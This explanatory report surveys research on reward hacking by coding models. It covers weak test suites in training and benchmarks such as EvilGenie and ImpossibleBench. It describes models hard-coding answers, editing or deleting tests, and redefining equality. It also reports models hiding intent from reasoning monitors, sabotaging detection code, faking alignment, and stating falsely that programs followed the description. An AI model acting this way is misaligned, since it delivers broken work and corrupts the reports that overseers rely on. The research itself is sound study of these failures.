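To find out whether better tests produce better models, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original CodeContests tests and on their improved CodeContests+ tests. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 contest problems, comparing tests from TACO, an existing dataset, with their own HardTests suite. Both teams then measured the trained models on LiveCodeBench problems.

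| Experiment | Trained on weaker tests | Trained on stronger tests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, easy problems | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, hard problems | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |
| He and colleagues, one try per problem | 37.0% | 39.4% | 2.5 |
| He and colleagues, ten tries per problem | 57.1% | 64.8% | 7.6 |

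Training on the stronger tests gave better results in every row. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% with one try and 56.2% with ten, so training on TACO's tests slightly lowered its one-try score.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of false positives, because the weaker tests also rejected more correct programs. For over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues checked, the old CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Many of the test inputs were invalid, and the dataset had no way to recognise alternative correct answers. Even a model that solves such a problem will seldom be rewarded. HardTests likewise made fewer errors of both kinds than TACO. Among programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HardTests accepted 92% of the correct ones, compared with 79% for TACO. Of the programs HardTests accepted, 79% were correct, compared with 61% for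 TACO.

The evaluation by He and colleagues was also small, with 105 problems, so the 2.5-point difference amounts to fewer than three problems. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to 4,989 problems, choosing answers that passed HardTests, answers that failed, or a random mixture. With one try per problem, the models scored 36.0%, 34.0% and 32.8%, respectively. The mixture would normally fall between the other two, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The larger gap with ten tries is better evidence that test quality mattered.

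### A test of natural false positives

Zhang compared MBPP's original tests with the extra tests from MBPP+ by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, with five runs for each set of tests. Zhang decided on the main analysis before the runs began.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training than the models trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.2 points lower on 292 held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points.

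The weak tests reinforced wrong programs. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, and Zhang judged 48% of these to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as errors in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to those programs.

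But the share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in later runs with two other small models. The models had already made the same mistakes before training. The model also did not settle on one wrong solution. On the task with the largest lasting group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Zhang concluded that the weak tests had mostly let existing errors through and had not taught the model to exploit them.

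The false positives were concentrated in 77 of the 250 tasks, where they made up 46% of the rewarded programs, compared with 2% on the other 173. Zhang had identified the 77 before training by sampling 16 programs per task and checking which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Developers could use the same check to decide which test suites to repair first. Repairing the 18 worst would remove about half of the false positives.

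The result may not apply to larger models or longer training. Both groups of models gained less than 3 points on the held-out tasks, so they learned too little for bad tests to do much harm. MBPP's tests also seem to have been far more reliable than some contest tests. In He and colleagues' comparison, only 18% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed TACO's tests on the hardest problems were correct.

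### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report experiments with random errors in the test results. When they reversed the results for up to 15% of whole groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the best reward from training without errors. Reversing 10% of the results for individual programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Random errors change from one attempt to the next, so a model cannot learn to cause them.

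A predictable error can do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another false reward worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the frequency of errors matters less than whether the model can find and repeat them.

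The risk increases if a program can change its own tests or the script that runs them. GenProg's PHP patches had passed by accidentally breaking the test script. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, models could overwrite the code that graded them. Repeated rewards led Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to do so in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct. Models exploited the grader most readily when they seldom earned a reward by solving the task.

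Models can also learn shortcuts from examples before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained shortcuts. Two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to exploit the tests, and their real performance levelled off.

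### What developers reported about their own models

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 document on the model's abilities and risks, that the model sometimes hard-coded expected test results or edited the tests to match its code. This usually happened after several attempts at a general solution had failed. The model often added a comment identifying the special case, which made the problem easier to spot.

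Anthropic attributed the behaviour to *reward hacking* during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means scoring well on the rewarded measure without doing the intended task. The company noticed the behaviour during training but only partly corrected it before release. It suggested that users ask explicitly for general solutions and watch for long cycles of editing and testing.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, did about two-thirds less hard-coding than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had monitored training more closely and made the training tasks harder to exploit. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the system card does not show how much each change contributed.

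OpenAI found reward hacking in coding tasks while training a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used another language model as a monitor. The monitor caught far more hacks when it was given the model's reasoning than when it was given only the actions. The researchers then penalized the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The model learned to exploit the tests without revealing its intent in its reasoning, so the researchers advised developers against training a model's reasoning this way.

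Closer monitoring and stronger tests address different faults. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a deliberate shortcut, but a model that misunderstands task 11 is not taking one. Better tests would catch that mistake, but they may not help if the model can edit them.

### Whether shortcuts spread to other behaviour

Since a model uses the same weights for all its work, rewarding shortcuts in code might change how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), as follows:

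1. The researchers started with a model that had completed only its initial training on text.
2. They gave it information about ways to exploit coding tests, either in additional training documents or in its prompt.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training process, chosen because a model could exploit them.
4. They tested its behaviour in unrelated situations.

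The model learned to exploit the tests and also began to behave badly in other situations. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour *emergent misalignment*. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

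The study shows that the spread can happen in realistic training tasks, but not how often it happens in normal development, because the researchers chose tasks they knew to be exploitable and told the model how to exploit them. The results also may not apply to ordinary false positives. A program that deletes every occurrence in task 11 is an honest mistake. Zhang notes that such mistakes lack the cheating that seems to cause the wider effect, but did not test for that effect.

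One proposed remedy is to tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is expected. To demonstrate this, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

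They then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of reward hacks. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers to other questions, although some prompts could still bring out misaligned behaviour afterwards. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, including the reward hacks. The experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples instead of reinforcement learning.

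Anthropic's study tried inoculation during reinforcement learning, with prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model exploited the tests in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75–90% lower. Inoculation may depend on wording and timing. Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

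Another approach is to teach a model good principles before reinforcement learning begins. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then ran reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks with both the original model and the versions given this character training. They measured hacking mainly on impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the task description.

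On one set of these tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, even when about a quarter of the training rewarded answers that followed the constitution. Those answers came from single-turn conversations, and the effect did not carry over to coding. But on text-based tasks unlike the coding exercises, the character-trained models still hacked only about half as often as the original model. On another set of coding tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where hacking was harder to detect.

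Khursheed and colleagues found that reward hacking spread to other misbehavior much less than Anthropic had found. After training on the exploitable tasks, the models took harmful actions slightly more often in a simulated workplace, but severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero. One character-trained model also lied more on a test of honesty, but training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks had a similar effect, so reward hacking may not have been the cause.

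The difference from Anthropic's result may be due to the starting model, since gpt-oss-20b had already received safety training and Anthropic's had not. It may also be due to how the models learned about the shortcuts, since Khursheed and colleagues did not add documents explaining them. Their study covers a single 20-billion-parameter model, with one character-training run for each version of the constitution. Every coding task in the reward-hacking training was exploitable, which is probably a much higher share than in normal training.

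## How often current models hard-code answers, 2025–2026

Training on test results can teach a model to exploit tests, but released models do so at very different rates. The rate depends largely on whether a correct program can pass the tests. On problems with sound tests, three coding agents from 2025 hard-coded answers in about 1% of attempts. When researchers changed a test to contradict the task description, several models passed it in most attempts, while two models from late 2026 never did.

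### Hard-coding, heuristics and altered tests

Published rates often combine three behaviours:

- *Hard-coding* is what Austin and colleagues' model did when it wrote a Woodall function that returned True only for 383. If an agent can open the test file, it can also write a program that looks up the answers there.
- A *heuristic solution* uses a real method that handles only part of the problem. For example, a program might search every possibility when the input is small and return 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right.
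- *Altering the tests* means changing the expected results or the script that runs the tests. The program itself stays as wrong as it was.

It is not always clear whether a program has hard-coded its answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a program that calculated the right decimal number, then compared it with values from the tests to print as many digits as each test required. A language model judging the program classified this as reward hacking. The researchers disagreed, because the program had solved the problem and had copied only the format.

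### EvilGenie: hard-coding when most tasks are solvable

EvilGenie uses 154 problems that LiveCodeBench rates as hard. An agent works for up to ten minutes in a directory that contains the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, a file of test cases with their answers, and a script that runs them. The agent can read and change all of these files. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

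For nine problems, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. One problem allows any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For the input 1, every pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). A program that doesn't hard-code the answer is very unlikely to print that pair.

The table shows the results for three companies' own coding agents. (Codex here is OpenAI's current agent, not the 2021 model of the same name.)

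| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 clear problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| **9 ambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Heuristic solution | 11% | 22% | 0% |

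On the clear problems, Codex hard-coded answers once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences among the agents on nine ambiguous problems. But the increase in hard-coding from clear to ambiguous problems is much too large to be due to chance.

Claude Code wrote heuristic solutions for 30 clear problems, but 24 of these solutions failed the visible tests, so most would not have raised a score. The published percentages imply that 70 of its programs passed the visible tests. Six of the 70 were heuristic and one contained hard-coded answers. One of Codex's 114 passing programs contained hard-coded answers.

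Hard-coding does not always get a program past the visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded only a few of the expected answers in each of three programs, and two of them failed other visible tests. A study that examines only passing programs would miss failed attempts like these.

Gemini's changes to the test files did not help it pass. It once had trouble running the test script and edited it, which removed the time limit, but its final program was correct. It deleted test files only after its program had passed, probably because its developers had trained it to clean up its own temporary files.

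### What held-out tests and automated judges miss

No hard-coded program for a clear problem passed the held-out tests, but these tests are less effective at detecting heuristic programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests because both sets came from the same LiveCodeBench test suite, which covered the possible inputs poorly. Holding out part of a suite cannot expose failures on kinds of input that the suite never tests.

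Errors in the tests can also let hard-coded answers pass. For one ambiguous problem, the tests required an answer containing 0, although the problem statement allowed only positive numbers. A program with a special rule that reproduces this mistake can pass held-out tests that contain the same mistake. The held-out tests also failed four programs that did not hard-code answers, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case.

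Gabor and colleagues got better results when they used language models as judges. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 made no errors in judging programs by Codex and Claude Code. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, even counting those from the ambiguous problems. The researchers read every program that a check had flagged but only some of the others, so EvilGenie's rates are lower bounds.

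Judges may do much worse on larger projects. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* with TRACE, a collection of 517 programming sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Of these, 268 contain a reward hack, such as targeting particular test cases or raising a time limit instead of making the code faster. Three software engineers checked the sessions and rejected about a fifth of the original set.

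GPT-5.2 was the best detector, scoring 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The 63% is an F1 score, which falls both when a detector misses hacks and when it flags honest work, though the paper describes it as the share of hacks detected.

More than half the sessions in TRACE contain a hack by design, and Claude was instructed to make the hacks hard to notice. TRACE therefore measures detection and cannot show how often models hard-code answers. Its results suggest that rates based on automated judges could be too low for large projects.

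### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the need for a judge by building tasks that no correct program can pass:

1. *Choose the tasks.* The benchmark uses 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
2. *Change a test.* Claude Sonnet 4 writes two versions of each task. The *one-off* version changes one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the same input must give both 2 and 3.
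3. *Check the change.* For the SWE-bench tasks, both the gold patch and an empty patch must fail the new tests. The LiveCodeBench tasks had no such check.
4. *Run the model.* The model can see the tests and, if it has tools, edit them. It can submit several times and learns which tests failed. Its instructions are to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop if it finds a flawed test.
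5. *Count the passes.* Any pass breaks the instructions, so the ideal score is zero.

GPT-5 had these pass rates:

| Source of tasks | One-off version | Conflicting version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | 1% |

Models passed in four ways: they edited the tests, special-cased the tested input, stored extra information between calls, or redefined equality between values. The last two suit the conflicting version, where no fixed answer can satisfy both tests. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a counter to a Django function so that the second call returned a different database name from the first. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any string.

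To pass the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited it. GPT-5's 76% is therefore largely hard-coding, but a similar figure for a Claude model would not be. On the conflicting version, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in at least 14% of theirs.

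### How instructions and access change the rate

Zhong and colleagues chose their strict instructions after trying looser ones. When the looser instructions only asked for a function matching the specification and forbade changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strict instructions cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original problems.

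It mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The researchers also tested four other changes there:

- *Hiding the tests* brought the rate close to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks.
- *Making the tests read-only* kept normal performance and prevented test edits. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, and did not stop special-casing.
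- *Allowing the model to stop* and ask for a person's help lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- *Allowing repeated submissions* raised the average rate from 33% to 38%, while the average score on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Unexpectedly, models passed the impossible version more often when the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, a model may need more time to understand the code before it can find even a shortcut.

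### Why the two studies give such different rates

GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7% of EvilGenie's clear problems and passed 76% of ImpossibleBench's one-off SWE-bench tasks, which can only be passed with an incorrect solution. Most of this gap comes from the design of the tasks. An agent that solves an EvilGenie problem passes the tests and has no reason to cheat, whereas a correct solution to an ImpossibleBench task always fails a test.

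GPT-5's results within ImpossibleBench also depend on the type of programming. A contest problem defines the right answer exactly, so a wrong expected result is plainly an error, whereas a GitHub issue usually leaves details open, and a model may treat the test as supplying them. This would also help explain why GPT-5 passed fewer of the conflicting tasks, where the tests cannot all be right, although those tasks are harder to pass by any method.

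EvilGenie's ambiguous problems are the most similar to ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rank in opposite order on the two sets. With tools, GPT-5 passed about 0% of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, while they hard-coded answers on 44% and 33% of the ambiguous problems, respectively. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to write in a correct but arbitrary answer, such as 20250126 and 1, than a wrong one. ImpossibleBench's instructions to stop at a flawed test probably also lowered its rates. EvilGenie includes failed attempts at hard-coding in its count, while ImpossibleBench counts only passes.

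### The share of ordinary passes

Neither study measures how often passing programs on an ordinary benchmark contain hard-coded answers. Both let agents see tests that HumanEval and SWE-bench keep hidden, and a model cannot easily copy answers it has not seen. MBPP, however, lists its assertions in the standard prompt. ImpossibleBench's rates also apply only to tasks that cannot be passed honestly, and the number of such tasks varies between benchmarks.

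Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and agents can see the tests. An agent solves 80% of the sound tasks honestly and games 76% of the impossible ones. If one task is impossible, about 1% of the agent's passes are violations. If 16 are impossible, the share rises to about 15%, even though the agent behaves the same way.

Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They used language models to judge whether each pass came from solving the task. A pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. Two researchers also judged a sample of 39 attempts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

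The table shows the share of passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro with at least one violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most of these violations, the agent copied the developer's fix from the project's commit history rather than hard-coding an answer. A copied fix may be correct, so the rates show how many passes failed to measure programming ability, not how many programs were wrong.

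The audit found hard-coded output on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An agent had to compute a code from an image and knew the first six characters of the right answer. It added an invented constant to the calculation, and the result began with those six characters. Violations of all kinds were rarer on this benchmark. They affected 13% of the tasks compared for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra.

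### Contradictory tests and the models of late 2026

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave newer models 20 small Python tasks. Each came with a description and five tests, one of which contradicted the description. One task, for example, was to recognise palindromes regardless of capital letters and punctuation, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the description and leave the test file alone, but also that the task was accepted when all tests passed.

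Each model attempted every task six times. In some attempts, the prompt mentioned repeated failure, a threat of shutdown, or a human auditor who would review every change.

| Model | Passed the contradictory test or edited the test file | Edited the test file | Changed the program to pass | Explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0 | – |
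| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 | 69 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 | 65 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 0 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models left the test failing every time and reported the problem in 238 of 240 attempts.

The column for changed programs covers more than hard-coding. In a search task, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept a correct method but added a line that returned the expected value for the exact list in the test, which is hard-coding in the strict sense. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped a rule that the description required, so its program was wrong for many inputs. The paper counts both as special-casing and gives no separate rate for hard-coding.

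Ozer and Nti's instruction that all tests must pass resembles the loosest wording in ImpossibleBench. Under that wording, GPT-5 also passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% does not show an increase over GPT-5's 2.9% or 76% in ImpossibleBench.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) used ImpossibleBench itself to study agents that keep notes from earlier, harmless sessions. These are the rates for runs that finished within the message limit:

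| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

The notes raised the rate for four of the five models. They also changed the method, with Claude Opus 4.8 editing tests in 21% of all sessions without notes and 68% with them. Testing an agent with no history could therefore underestimate what it does after weeks of use.

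### Whether more capable models do it more

The evidence is mixed on whether newer and stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher cheating rates on ImpossibleBench, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants clues to the answers where agents may find them, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and used a smaller share of those they found. That comparison covered tasks such as locating photographs and designing proteins, not programming.

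Gabor and colleagues ran ten models on EvilGenie with the same simple agent and found no significant trend in hard-coding over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hard-coded answers to clearly stated problems far more often than the others, which fits Anthropic's account of that model. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hard-coded answers less often. The researchers warn that later models solve more of a fixed set of problems, so they may still hard-code answers on harder tasks.

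*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found better results for stronger models. Agents built 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, using visible tests of single features. Held-out tests then checked combinations of those features. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the held-out ones.

The paper calls the whole difference between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. Usually the agents had built each feature separately and the parts did not work together. In the clearest case of hard-coding, an agent building a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program could not compile code, and it passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run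 was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

A stronger model solves more tasks honestly and so needs shortcuts less often, but it is also better at finding them. The first effect can lower the rate of shortcuts on EvilGenie and SpecBench, where most tasks are solvable, but not on ImpossibleBench, where none are.

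Ability still cannot explain most of the variation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are both strong recent models, but they hard-coded answers at rates of 86% and 0% on the same tasks. Training alone can change a model's rate substantially, as it did when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for exploiting tests. Differences in how developers train their models are a more likely explanation than ability.

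The SWE-bench Pro rates are even harder to interpret as a trend. They rose over several releases, then dropped sharply for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the same 36 tasks, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four, so passing fewer tasks doesn't fully explain Fable 5.1's drop. But Luo, Luu and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet and the commit history, so some of the change may come from the test environment.

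### Confusion, compliance or cheating

A model may pass a test that contradicts the description without intending to cheat, because it may infer that the test is right and the description is out of date, or that the user cares most about passing. Gabor and colleagues say that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when the instructions forbid it. Ozer and Nti's instructions also gave the agents two incompatible aims.

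Ozer and Nti repeated their experiment but also told the agents that the description takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that they could report the conflict. None of the seven models broke the rules in 280 attempts. Models that put passing the tests above all else would probably not have changed their behaviour so easily.

Confusion nevertheless does not explain the original results well. In 454 of the 467 attempts that broke the rules, the model's reasoning identified the contradiction between the test and the description. In 161, it described the model's approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating. Two language models made these judgments, and although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a subject of the study, they agreed well. The true numbers may be higher because two of the tested models supplied only summaries of their reasoning.

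Compliance explains the behavior of some models better than others. Kimi K3 usually changed its program to pass the test, explained why, and asked for the test to be corrected, much as an employee might follow an instruction while objecting to it. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, and 64 of its 120 reports stated or implied that the program followed the description. A user reading one of those 64 reports would have no reason to look for the special case.

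GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench even though the instructions told it to stop if a test was flawed, so compliance does not explain the result. But the harness kept returning failed tests and asking for another attempt. When GPT-5 was given a way to end the task and ask for help, its pass rate fell to 9%.
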